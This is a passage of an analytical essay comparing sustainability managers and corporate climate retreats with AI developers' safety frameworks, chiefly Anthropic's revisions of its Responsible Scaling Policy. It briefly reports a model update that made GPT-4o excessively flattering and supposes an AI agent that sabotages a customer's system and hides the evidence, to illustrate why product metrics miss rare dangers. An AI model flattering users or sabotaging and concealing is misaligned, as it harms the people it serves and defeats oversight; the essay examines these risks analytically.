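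A law can change which measures are profitable. If the plant had to pay a carbon price of $250 a tonne, capturing 500,000 tonnes would save it $125 million a year. After running costs that leaves $100 million, and the capture plant pays for itself in three years. The manager could then propose it in the same terms she used for the compressed air. In this respect a sustainability manager's ability to persuade depends heavily on what governments do, so a manager who wants large cuts may need to care more about the carbon price than about how she presents her case.

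Defenders of the business case would say that three-year payback is too crude a picture of it, because a measure can also bring returns by pleasing investors, attracting recruits or heading off a lawsuit. A resourceful manager can often find a return of this kind, which widens the range of things she can propose. But such returns are hard to quantify, and they tend to lose to a definite $300 million. They also support some measures more reliably than others. *Living with contradictions*, by Allen, Marshall and Easterby-Smith, quotes an energy-industry manager who asked his chief executive why the company was measuring its global footprint. The chief executive answered that investors expected it and that the company would not otherwise be doing it. Investors had given the company a business case for measuring its emissions, but that did not amount to a business case for cutting them.

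### The strain of the job

Colleagues called some of the managers in the 2012 study "tree huggers". This label hurts their work, because people who see a manager as an environmentalist first discount her figures along with her opinions. Speaking as a rational manager is partly a defence against this. An Italian insurance manager went further, telling her interviewers that her colleagues called her a hyena. She said people took her for a do-gooder because of her Calvinist education, but she was against do-gooders.

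Some of the Australian interviewees had learned how far they could push, and some made a point of switching off at home, though home could also be where a person was most openly an activist. These are understandable ways to last in the job, but learning how far to push is hard to tell apart from giving up. A manager who stops raising the capture plant because the moment is wrong behaves the same way as one who has stopped believing in it, and after enough years she may not be sure herself why she stopped. Meyerson and Scully's worry about assimilation applies here, even though these managers have the cause in their job descriptions.

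*'Activists in a Suit'* takes its title from a manager called Renato (a pseudonym), who said he could have protested outside companies with long hair and sandals, but nobody would have listened. He chose to accept the compromises and described his work as being an activist in a suit. Another interviewee wanted to be a virus that changed the company's DNA, and a third thought of herself as a parent whose duty was to become unnecessary. Luca Carollo and Marco Guerci, who ran the study, see images like Renato's as a way to hold two conflicting ideas of oneself without giving up either.

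Renato's argument may well be right, but he can't easily check it. He sees the colleagues who listen to him, but not what would have happened if he had protested from outside the company. The argument also makes his job easier to bear, which is a reason to be a little careful with it.

The clearest strain in the Italian interviews is that sustainability takes decades, while the managers had to justify themselves every quarter. A railway company's sustainability manager compared himself to an internal auditor, someone nobody sees but everybody knows is necessary, and said that he was always under scrutiny. He had to show energy savings or good publicity, or colleagues would think of him as "nice-to-have". Like the business case, that pressure favours measures that can show results by the end of the year. One manager said that she got far more satisfaction from schools and public talks than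 from anyone inside the company, and someone in her position could drift towards the work where people are pleased to see her.

Self-doubt doesn't always do harm. In *It's Not Easy Being Green*, Sonenshein, DeCelles and Dutton (2013) studied people who support environmental issues at work, at home or at school. These supporters thought well of themselves for what they could contribute but also doubted whether they were doing enough. In a second, quantitative study, the researchers sorted people into self-affirmers, self-critics and self-equivocators according to how they combined these judgements, and related the groups to what people did for the environment. Even the most dedicated had doubts, and whether those doubts spurred them on or wore them down depended on how they otherwise judged themselves.

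These were supporters in general, not only people paid to manage sustainability, and some advice for supporters doesn't suit managers. Rice Business' *Advocacy at Work*, written for employee activists, suggests that someone who can't get recycling going at the office should recycle more in the neighbourhood. That is sensible for an accountant who cares about waste, and it may keep her motivated until she tries again at work. A sustainability manager at an oil company who did the same could feel effective without making progress on the work she was hired to do.

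### Colleagues who feel no strain

Most of the people a sustainability manager has to persuade seem fairly comfortable. Allen and colleagues studied 14 senior managers in the northern European energy and power industry, chosen because they had no formal responsibility for sustainability. They interviewed 13 by telephone at the end of 2009, then interviewed those in Britain again a year later, along with one newcomer. Before the second round, the managers received a two-page summary of the apparent contradictions between their environmental concerns and their work.

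None of the 14 managers doubted that sustainability mattered, and when asked about their concerns, they named climate change as a serious threat. Yet seven expressed no tension with their work and no worry about the consequences for themselves. Three saw a tension but were not worried, and four expressed both tension and worry. When the researchers asked one of the first seven about the contradiction, he said he didn't have a tension. Earlier studies, including the one by Wright and colleagues, had found people working to build a coherent account of themselves, but most of these managers didn't appear to need one.

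The researchers identified nine ways that managers deflected the problem. The most common, used by seven managers, was to hold others responsible, such as politicians, consumers, bigger companies or China. Others said that business can respond only to financial reasons, or that growth is inevitable. A few separated their personal view from their business view, and one asked at the start of her interview which the researcher wanted. Only one of the 14 managers questioned economic growth itself, and only he left his job over it. Friends in renewable energy treated him as the enemy, which may have made the contradiction harder for him to ignore.

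The finding contradicts the Australian and Italian studies less than it appears to, because those studies interviewed people whose job titles make them face the question every day. The sample is also small, and the first author knew the interviewees from his work as a consultant on market growth, so they may have readily used business language with him.

The way the seven untroubled managers talked is the most awkward finding for sustainability managers. All seven presented environmental and economic goals as going together, and one used energy efficiency and product lifecycle costs as synonyms for sustainability. These managers are the audience for the business case, and this is how they understood it. A sustainability manager who spends ten years telling colleagues that being green saves money may persuade them, but leave them believing that saving money is all being green requires.

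### Interviews with responsible-AI staff

The closest counterpart to these studies in the AI industry concerns people who work on "responsible AI" or "AI ethics", which usually means making products fairer, more private and less likely to harm users. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed technology workers responsible for bringing ethics into product development. They found that company policies, everyday practice and results did not match, which sociologists call decoupling. The interviews took place before AI developers began publishing safety frameworks, so they describe an earlier state of the industry.

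These ethics workers struggled to get priority in companies organised around product launches. They also found ethics hard to quantify where managers' goals were set as metrics, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. People who raised ethical problems took on considerable personal risk, especially those from marginalised backgrounds. A sustainability manager would find most of this familiar. However, she can at least say how many tonnes of emissions a measure would cut, even if the measure isn't profitable, while an ethics worker may have no agreed unit for the harm.

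In *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Angelina Wang, Teresa Datta and John Dickerson (2024) asked 16 practitioners what had moved their companies to take responsible AI more seriously. The answers conflicted, and the researchers concluded that no strategy is guaranteed to work. Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Jonathan Mayer (2024) looked more closely at tactics in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, based on interviews with 26 professionals. These professionals had little formal authority over products, but they made headway by presenting ethics as a response to regulation or as product quality assurance. Both arguments resemble the business case.

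The drawback was also much the same. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", a narrow version of the work that has difficulty with problems other than compliance issues and product defects. They based this conclusion about AI companies on their own interviews, so it gives some independent support to the pattern in the sustainability studies.

None of this shows directly how alignment researchers at the leading developers argue with their managers. Their colleagues may need less convincing about the danger. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers at universities and at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviews were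 about beliefs, so they can't show how much this belief changes anyone's work. But all 14 energy managers accepted that sustainability mattered, and half of them saw no conflict with their jobs, so an AI safety researcher shouldn't assume that a colleague who agrees about the danger will support a delay.

### Safety as product reliability

For AI safety staff, the equivalent of the sales course is arguing that a safer model is a better product. The best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers and say which they prefer, and the developer trains a second model to predict those preferences. The developer then trains the first model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers interested in alignment helped develop it as a step towards making AI systems do what people want.

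Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to versions of GPT-3, the company's large language model at the time, in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). People preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original with 175 billion. This was a strong business case for alignment research, which had made a model more useful to customers than one over a hundred times its size. OpenAI made the trained models the default for developers who used its service.

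As with the insurance course, the alignment researchers got wider adoption than any warning would have brought them. They also learned a great deal from the method's use in real products. But the framing left out the harder part of the problem. The method rewards answers that people approve of, so it helps only where people can tell a good answer from a bad one, and alignment researchers worry most about systems whose work people can't check. Customers who are happy with the chatbot have no particular reason to pay for research on that problem.

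Some critics think the method did harm by making language models commercially attractive sooner. Paul Christiano, one of its inventors, replied in 2023 that holding it back would mostly have kept people underestimating what models could do, which would have made later progress faster and more abrupt. His argument holds only if the delay would have been useless, which isn't obvious, since a few extra years might have given safety researchers time. The sustainability case lacks this risk of making the product more attractive, since better insulation at a refinery doesn't usually draw new customers to oil.

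The reliability argument can also fail inside a company when customers like the dangerous behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering and agreeable, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) explains that some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company launched it anyway because the measured tests looked good and users in trials seemed to like the new version. Ali and colleagues' interviewees had described the same problem, in which good metrics outweigh a judgement that has no number behind it. OpenAI said afterwards that it would be willing to block a launch because of such judgements. The testers gained influence because a faulty product had publicly embarrassed the company, and safety improvements at many companies come about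 this way.

Product reliability is a poor guide to rare dangers because it is measured by complaints. Suppose customers give an AI agent a million tasks. It fails at 1% of them in ordinary ways, and in one task it deliberately sabotages the customer's system and hides the evidence. Halving the ordinary failures would remove 5,000 complaints, while preventing the sabotage would remove one at most, since the customer might never notice it. A product team that prioritizes by complaints will reasonably fix the ordinary failures first, and will keep doing so for a long time.

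An AI developer has a stronger financial reason than an oil company to prevent some disasters, because it can be sued if its model breaks into someone's computers, while oil producers don't have to pay for their share of a heat wave's damage. But the developer can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance of an accident that does $10 trillion of damage, and the developer is worth $500 billion. The expected harm to the world is $10 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $500 million. A safety researcher with a $2 billion plan to prevent the accident would have no business case, even though the plan would prevent $10 billion of expected harm.

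## How climate commitments weakened over ten years

Most of the researchers cited so far spoke to each manager once, so they could not see what became of the commitments those managers were working on. Christopher Wright and Daniel Nyberg, who had helped to run the 2012 Australian interviews, followed five large companies operating in Australia from 2005 to 2015. *An Inconvenient Truth* (2017) reports the results, drawing on 70 interviews and 377 documents. All five companies had publicly presented themselves as leaders on climate change, but by 2015 they were all treating it as an ordinary commercial matter, and two had moved further into fossil fuels.

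The five were a bank, an insurer, a manufacturer, a media company and an energy company. Wright and Nyberg disguised their names.

### Framing, localizing and normalizing

Wright and Nyberg divide the decline into stages. In the framing stage, senior executives decide what sort of problem climate change is for their company. They associate it with innovation, opportunity and leadership, and leave out sacrifice, regulation and the possibility that the company will have to cut back its business. The company then makes a broad public statement, which leaves it open to questions about its sincerity.

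In the localizing stage, managers turn the statement into things the company does, such as saving energy, selling "green" products and running staff programmes. They measure each one (money saved, units sold, employees who say they are proud to work there) and promote the results to colleagues, customers and politicians. They rely on the business case most at this stage.

In the normalizing stage, executives bring the climate work back into line with profit. They wind down the unprofitable parts and fold the rest into a wider programme with a name like "sustainability" or "resilience", so an outsider can't easily tell how much of it concerns the climate.

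In Wright and Nyberg's account, criticism moves a company from one stage to the next. After the company makes its first grand statements, employees, customers and journalists accuse it of hypocrisy, so managers produce measures they can point to. Then shareholders, politicians and other managers ask what the measures earn. Each time managers answer their critics, they tie the climate work more closely to profit, which leaves it with little other support when it conflicts with profit. Campaigners' accusations of greenwashing therefore seem to help start the process, but they may also be why the company did anything at all. All five companies faced criticism, so the study can't separate the two effects.

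### EnergyCo

The energy company, which Wright and Nyberg call EnergyCo, bought wind and hydroelectric generation in 2005. The purchases gave it a cleaner business it could grow and made its claim to leadership believable. In 2009, while the Australian parliament was debating an emissions trading scheme, the company set up a team to work on carbon pricing. This was a nearly pure example of localizing, because a carbon price puts a dollar value on each tonne of emissions.

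In 2012 EnergyCo bought coal-fired power stations. In 2014 it lobbied the government to lower the national renewable energy target, which obliged electricity retailers to buy a set amount of renewable power each year. The next year, Parliament cut the 2020 target from 41,000 to 33,000 gigawatt-hours.

The lobbying follows fairly naturally from the purchase. More wind power lowers the wholesale price of electricity, so a company that has just bought coal stations loses money. An EnergyCo that owned only wind farms and dams would also have disliked low prices, but it could have earned more by building under a high target. The coal stations changed what the company wanted from the government, so anyone inside who still argued for a high target now had to argue against a large recent investment.

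Buying an existing power station does not in itself add carbon dioxide to the air, because the seller would have kept running it. EnergyCo's reported emissions rose sharply, but the effect on the climate depends on how long it kept the stations open and on how much its lobbying contributed to the lower target, which nobody has a good way of measuring.

### The other four

| Company | Early position on climate change | Later |
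|---|---|---|
| GlobalCo, the manufacturer | Sold a range of products on their environmental benefits | Turned to oil sands and fracking after its head of eco-products resigned |
| InsureCo, the insurer | Presented extreme weather as a threat to customers and to its own business | Retreated in 2008, after its chief executive left |
| The bank | Treated climate change as a business risk and an opportunity | Returned to ordinary commercial priorities |
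| The media company | Promoted climate action to its own staff and to the public | Returned to ordinary commercial priorities |

### Other explanations for the decline

Australia's politics may explain much of this. The country introduced a carbon price of A$23 a tonne in July 2012, and a new government repealed it two years later. Managers had used the price to justify many of their measures, and the repeal removed that justification. Wright and Nyberg end their summary for LSE Business Review, *We can't rely on corporations to save us from climate change* (2018), by calling for mandatory regulation of fossil fuel extraction and use.

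But the dates don't fit the repeal very well. EnergyCo bought its coal stations in 2012, the year the carbon price began. InsureCo retreated in 2008, when a newly elected government was promising emissions trading and regulation seemed likely. The political explanation could still hold for EnergyCo if it expected the repeal. By 2012 the opposition had vowed to repeal the carbon price and was well ahead in the polls. Suppose the price would cost a coal station A$100 million a year, and the seller cuts the asking price by ten years of that cost. A buyer who expects repeal after two years expects to gain A$800 million, ignoring interest. So a carbon price that looks temporary may even encourage a bold company to buy coal, though this doesn't explain InsureCo's retreat.

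InsureCo's case suggests a simpler explanation, that the commitment depended on one person. Its chief executive left in the year of the financial crisis, an especially bad time for a successor to inherit an expensive climate commitment. GlobalCo's turn to oil sands also followed a resignation. Wright and Nyberg's stages can accommodate these departures, since a new chief executive is often the person who does the normalizing. But if the outcome depends that much on who leaves, the stages explain less than they seem to.

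Another problem is that Wright and Nyberg picked companies that stood out for their enthusiasm, and companies picked at their most enthusiastic will probably become less so. If companies' interest in the climate drifted between 0 and 10 for no particular reason, averaging 5, researchers who chose five companies at 9 would find most of them lower ten years later, and could write a plausible history of each fall. Ruling this out would require following some companies that began at 2 to see whether they rose, which the study did not do.

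This kind of drift should bring an enthusiastic company back towards the average. It doesn't by itself explain why a company that had bought wind farms ended up lobbying against the renewable target, which looks like a move to below-average commitment. So the stages seem a fair description of how a commitment declines when it does, but five companies chosen this way can't show how often commitments decline.

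### BP and Shell

None of the five was an oil producer, but BP has now been through something like the same cycle twice. In an essay on his and Nyberg's book about corporations and the climate, Wright cites BP's "Beyond Petroleum" campaign of the early 2000s as infamous greenwashing. In 2020 BP went much further. It said that by 2030 it would cut oil and gas production by 40% from its 2019 level of 2.6 million barrels of oil equivalent a day and raise its low-carbon investment tenfold, to about $5 billion a year.

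In February 2023 BP reduced its planned production cut to 25%. In February 2025 it dropped the cut and told investors that it expected to produce between 2.3 and 2.5 million barrels a day in 2030. It planned to spend about $10 billion a year on oil and gas, and between $1.5 billion and $2 billion a year on its "transition" businesses, over $5 billion a year less than it had previously planned for them. Murray Auchincloss, then chief executive, said that BP's optimism about a fast transition had been misplaced.

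BP's original 2020 plan implied output of about 1.6 million barrels a day in 2030, and the middle of the new range is about 800,000 barrels a day higher. Burning all of the extra output would emit a little over 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. That figure overstates the effect of dropping the plan, because BP had meant to achieve part of the cut by selling fields, and the buyers would have kept pumping.

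Shell said in 2021 that its oil output had peaked and would fall by 1% to 2% a year. Under a new chief executive, Wael Sawan, it decided in 2023 to hold oil output steady until 2030. In March 2024 it loosened its 2030 target for emissions per unit of energy sold from a 20% cut to a cut of 15% to 20%, and dropped its target of a 45% cut by 2035. Shell kept its target of halving the emissions from its own operations by 2030, and was already more than halfway there. Those emissions are a small part of an oil company's total, but they are the part a sustainability manager can influence.

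The loss of a regulation does not explain either retreat. Shell loosened its targets while a Dutch court order to cut its net emissions by 45% was still in force (an appeal court overturned the order in November 2024). BP first cut back its climate plans because high oil prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made oil more attractive compared with wind farms. It announced that retreat on the day it reported the largest annual profit in its history. By 2025 BP was doing badly. Its shares had lagged behind its rivals' and an activist investor, Elliott Management, had bought a stake, so BP cut back its climate plans again. Wright and Nyberg's normalizing stage covers both of BP's retreats, though a theory that fits opposite circumstances this easily is hard to test.

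### Safety frameworks before 2026

Anthropic published the first safety framework by an AI developer in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy. The name is an example of framing in Wright and Nyberg's sense. Scaling means training larger and more capable models, and the name implies that the danger lies in doing so without safeguards, so a company that adds them may continue. Unlike the Australian companies, Anthropic wrote down a condition under which it would stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) restated the company's commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low.

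Much of what followed resembles localizing. Anthropic set capability thresholds, such as being able to give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, and required a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), for each. It tested its models against the thresholds, appointed a responsible officer and trained classifiers (smaller models that screen questions and answers) to block dangerous requests. It also had a business case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive, recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies then became much more interested in that practice, and he calls this the Race to the Top.

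The early revisions were small, and some of them loosened a rule just as it began to constrain the company. Anthropic reported in October 2024 that it had completed one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months so that staff would not rush. In May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders controlled by a state from the threats it must withstand, and the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, and eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied the standard to.

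Each change has a reasonable defence, since rushing a test makes it worse and few companies could stop a skilled spy among their own employees. But a company that revises its own rules has the most persuasive reasons for changing a rule when keeping it has become expensive.

The exception for competitors' behavior also grew. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Under the October 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, and would say so publicly. OpenAI included a similar clause in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, and Google DeepMind wrote that it might adopt some protections only if others did.

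### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on competitors and sections on two new kinds of document, a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The main differences from the version it replaced are these:

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Anthropic does not train or deploy the model | No general promise to pause |
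| A rival already has a comparable model | Anthropic might lower its safeguards, as an exception | Anthropic need not hold back |
| Safeguards for later, more dangerous models | Requirements on Anthropic | In part, recommendations to the whole industry |
| Safeguards already in place (ASL-3) | Required | Kept |
| Reporting | Mostly model by model | Risk Reports covering all deployed models, every three to six months |
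| Future safety work | Set by the next level's requirements | Published goals that Anthropic may change |

Newspapers reported that Anthropic had abandoned its central safety promise, which is a fair reading of the text. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, agrees that the pause commitment is gone but stresses that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards. One measure that moved into the industry recommendations was Security Level 4, the fourth of five levels of protection against model theft defined by the research institute RAND. It is meant to withstand most operations by leading state hackers.

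In its revision, Shell kept the target it was well on the way to meeting and dropped the distant one that would have constrained sales, much as Anthropic kept the safeguards it had already built and turned burdensome future ones into recommendations. Perhaps any organisation that revises its promises honestly would do this, since it knows how hard the finished work was and is only now finding out how hard the rest will be. Even so, "we have not lowered our current safeguards" is weak reassurance, because the promise mattered most for models that did not yet exist.

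### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite in a post the same day. It had hoped that its policy would lead other developers to adopt similar ones, and that these would become industry standards or inform laws. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, Anthropic said this had partly happened, and blamed the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal regulation. The newspaper summarised the new rule as saying that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one as good or better.

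Whether competition is a good reason not to pause depends on how much faster rivals would go. Suppose a careful developer adds 1 percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe and its careless rivals together add 5. If the careful developer stops, its rivals might pick up its customers and researchers and go faster. If that raises their share to 7 points, the total risk rises from 6 points to 7 and the pause does harm. If their share rises only to 5.5, the total falls and the pause is worth making. The company that would have to pause is the one estimating how much faster its rivals would go.

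Oil executives make the same argument, that if they don't pump the oil, someone else will. Most economists would say this is partly true. When one producer leaves a barrel in the ground, the price rises slightly, other producers replace part of the barrel, and customers do without the rest. The argument is stronger for AI in that a leading developer may be able to pass its safety methods on to rivals, while BP has nothing comparable to offer other oil producers. But a leading developer also weakens the argument by showing its rivals what is possible, and Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

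Another possible influence is SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks, which took effect in January 2026. Because the law enforces whatever a company has written, it gives companies a reason to write less, or to call a promise a goal. Anthropic did not give this as a reason, and the new version follows a long internal argument, so the timing may be coincidence.

Zvi Mowshowitz makes the critics' case in his newsletter post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He says the old policy somewhat strengthened safeguards, prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks, and provided the idea that California and New York later put into law. He also thanks Anthropic for announcing its change of mind before it broke the rule in practice. But he says that people had relied on the promises, and that breaking them makes future agreements harder, both between developers and with governments.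 Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the rewrite and joined Anthropic after it had made the promises, maintains that specific commitments were a mistake from the start.

Critics of this kind play the role that Wright and Nyberg describe critics playing in Australia. When outsiders punish a company more for breaking a promise than for never making one, a sensible company promises less. In his second article on the rewrite, Zvi Mowshowitz describes the new document as a plan of action with no real commitments, so it comes down to trusting Anthropic. A company can hardly break such a document, and critics will have less to accuse it of.

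### Commitments that Anthropic tightened

The companies Wright and Nyberg studied seem to have steadily weakened their commitments once normalizing began. Anthropic's record since February 2026 is more mixed. By Mowshowitz's reading, Version 3.0 partly restored the commitment on insiders, since security must now protect against them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave new powers to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and chooses some of its directors. The trust can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report and approves Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly.

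In the April changes, Anthropic also clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. This adds little, because Anthropic already had that freedom, just as oil companies are free to leave oil in the ground.

Anthropic has met some of its Roadmap goals early. In February it gave itself until January 2027 to build a method of finding jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal as completed on 6 October 2026. Anthropic had said it was moderately confident of success, so the goal was not trivial. But Anthropic itself chose the goal, set the date and assessed the result, much as companies do with most of the targets in their sustainability reports.

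Anthropic took the larger step in September 2026, when it gave outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, *Fortune*). Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had since begun working with them. No chief sustainability officer in the surveys described anything like an independent inspector based inside the company. An evaluator with this access can embarrass a company that quietly weakens a rule, but the access doesn't include the power to stop anything.

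Frequent revision also leaves a record of what changed. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, is the ninth in less than three years and includes a changelog. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) opens with a list of changes to the policy since the previous report, including new thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons. Someone who wants to check Anthropic can compare two files in an afternoon, whereas Wright and Nyberg needed 377 documents and ten years to reconstruct what the companies they studied had done.

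### The research threshold

In autumn 2026 the new policy faced its first serious test. One of its thresholds concerns AI research. Anthropic meets it if AI can replace all of its research staff at competitive cost, or if AI helps to double the pace of progress. If models speed up the development of better models, people may have too little time to check the new ones.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that credits a bot as co-author but quotes the filings directly, traces the matter through Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing. In early November, Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it said that its newest model did not meet the threshold, and on 10 November it said that the company had met it, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. These statements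 are consistent because the doubling concerns the company's progress over time, and no single model has to cause it. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Securities law holds a company liable for what it leaves out of a prospectus, which may have brought the news out sooner than the voluntary policy would have.

METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had reached a similar view. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had invited METR in and shown it internal data, but redacted much of what METR could publish, saying the details might help other developers go faster. That reason may well be sincere, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking the forecasts on which the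 determination rests.

The earlier policy had a closely related threshold, a dramatic acceleration in the rate of AI progress, which Anthropic listed in 2025 among those that would require safeguards beyond ASL-3. If that text still applied, Anthropic would have had to put those safeguards in place or hold back. Under the current version, as Zinner describes it, Anthropic plans to respond to meeting the threshold by recording critical development work, using AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, doing security research, and systematically testing its models' alignment. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

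Anthropic did voluntarily slow down a little. On 30 November, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors, and that it had put off the first stage of training its next model. No earlier version of the policy contained such a wait. Amodei recommended that the industry wait 60 to 90 days, and said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time.

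InsureCo and the other Australian companies talked less about climate change as they retreated, whereas Amodei has become more insistent about the danger of AI since the pledge was dropped. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says that AI developers need to slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely, and proposes legislation with compulsory risk assessments, audits and speed limits. He also calls stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable, but says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That commitment depends on what Anthropic believes, while the 2023 one depended on whether particular safeguards were in place, which other people could at least try to check.

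Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in the same month, so its managers will now hear from investors like those who asked BP what its wind farms were earning.

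## Whether sustainability officers change results

Five companies are too few to show whether a sustainability officer makes a difference. Researchers need to compare many companies that have one with similar companies that don't, on a measured outcome. Three groups have done this for large American companies, and their findings range from more pollution to a clear improvement.

### Toxic releases

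Kanashiro and Rivera (2019) studied the companies most like oil producers. American companies in many industries must report to the Environmental Protection Agency each year how much of certain toxic chemicals their plants release. The study covered the S&P 500 companies subject to this rule, 123 of them according to Peters, Romi and Sanchez (2018) in *The Influence of Corporate Sustainability Officers on Performance*. Kanashiro and Rivera checked whether the companies with a CSO polluted less between 2006 and 2011. They expected this, because a company under pressure to clean up has good reason to hire someone to lead the work.

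Kanashiro and Rivera found that companies with a chief sustainability officer (CSO) polluted more than those without one, except under strict environmental regulation, where having a CSO was associated with better environmental performance. They think enforcement makes the difference by adding monitoring and holding companies accountable for their emissions.

Kanashiro and Rivera found a link between CSOs and higher pollution, although it doesn't follow that the CSOs caused the pollution. Later papers sometimes soften this finding. Peters and colleagues describe it as evidence that the CSO's role might not be substantive outside strictly regulated groups, which sounds as if CSOs made no difference.

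Toxic releases also differ from carbon emissions. A refinery can cut its benzene releases without changing its carbon dioxide emissions. By 2006, American law had restricted many toxic chemicals for decades, but few American companies faced any limit on carbon dioxide. The half of the finding that favours CSOs therefore applies to a situation that hardly existed for carbon in the United States at the time.

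### Concerns on a rating agency's list

Peters and colleagues studied what happened after companies first appointed a CSO. They followed 419 S&P 500 companies from 2002 to 2008 and found 79 appointments, 39 of them in 2007. They counted any senior sustainability post, including titles such as Environmental Health and Safety Officer, so their definition is broader than Weinreb Group's.

Peters and colleagues measured results using data from KLD, a firm that rated companies for investors. KLD listed "concerns" about each company, covering the environment, community relations, human rights, employees, diversity and products. The average company had 2.4 concerns, and the worst had 11. They calculated how each company's total changed over the next one, two, three and four years, adjusting for size, profits, industry and board make-up. They also split the companies into those with fewer than two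 concerns beforehand and those with two or more.

In their estimates below, a positive number means that companies with a new CSO did better than comparable companies by that many concerns, and a star marks results that are unlikely to be due to chance.

| Years after the appointment | All companies | Fewer than two concerns before | Two or more concerns before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.16 | −0.20 | −0.15 |
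| 2 | −0.12 | 0.07 | −0.20 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.68* | −0.46 |
| 4 | −0.02 | 0.92* | −0.51 |

On average, appointing a CSO made no detectable difference. Companies that already had a good record improved after about three years, but those with a poor record did not. Peters and colleagues suggest that many appointments at the poor performers were ceremonial, made to satisfy outsiders.

The gains are worth taking seriously, but they rest on few cases. The sample shrinks from 1,768 company-years at one year to 838 at four, apparently because the later appointments drop out. Companies had made only 20 of the 79 appointments by the end of 2005, so the four-year results probably depend on about 20 CSOs, divided between the good and bad performers. A company with at most one concern has little room to improve, so a gain of nearly one concern must come largely from avoiding trouble that its peers ran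 into. That is a worthwhile result for a CSO, but it differs from cleaning up a company with a poor record.

Peters and colleagues also expected CSOs with expertise in sustainability to do better than those without. At companies with a poor record, hiring a CSO without expertise was associated with a worsening record for three years. But at companies with a good record, hiring a CSO without expertise was associated with larger gains than hiring an expert (1.64 concerns against 0.75 after four years). The researchers think a strong company culture may have educated the CSOs who lacked expertise. Their test of expertise may also have been too generous, since anyone who had been a director of a charity such as the Red Cross passed it.

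Only four of the study's 79 appointments were at oil companies, three in oil and gas production and one in refining, compared with 13 in food and 13 in chemicals.

### Good deeds and bad deeds

The most favourable results come from Fu, Tang and Chen's 2020 study of S&P 500 firms from 2005 to 2014, *Chief sustainability officers and corporate social (Ir)responsibility*. They separated responsible activities, meaning voluntary steps to improve social conditions, from irresponsible ones, which harm a group with a legitimate claim on the company. A company can do plenty of both. For example, an oil company might fund a school while one of its pipelines leaks nearby.

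The study's final sample had 442 firms. In INSEAD Knowledge's *How to Make the Most of a Chief Sustainability Officer*, Chen reports that firms with a chief sustainability officer (CSO) scored 3.338 units lower on irresponsible activities and 1.342 units higher on responsible ones. The researchers' explanation for the larger difference in irresponsible activities is that a CSO makes other executives notice social issues, and people notice bad news more readily than good news, so the company does more about a polluted river than about sick leave.

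The reduction in irresponsible activities was larger in "culpable" industries such as tobacco, and in companies whose board had a sustainability committee. This is encouraging for the comparison with AI developers, because safety staff mostly work to prevent harm, and tobacco companies are among the least promising employers for a chief sustainability officer.

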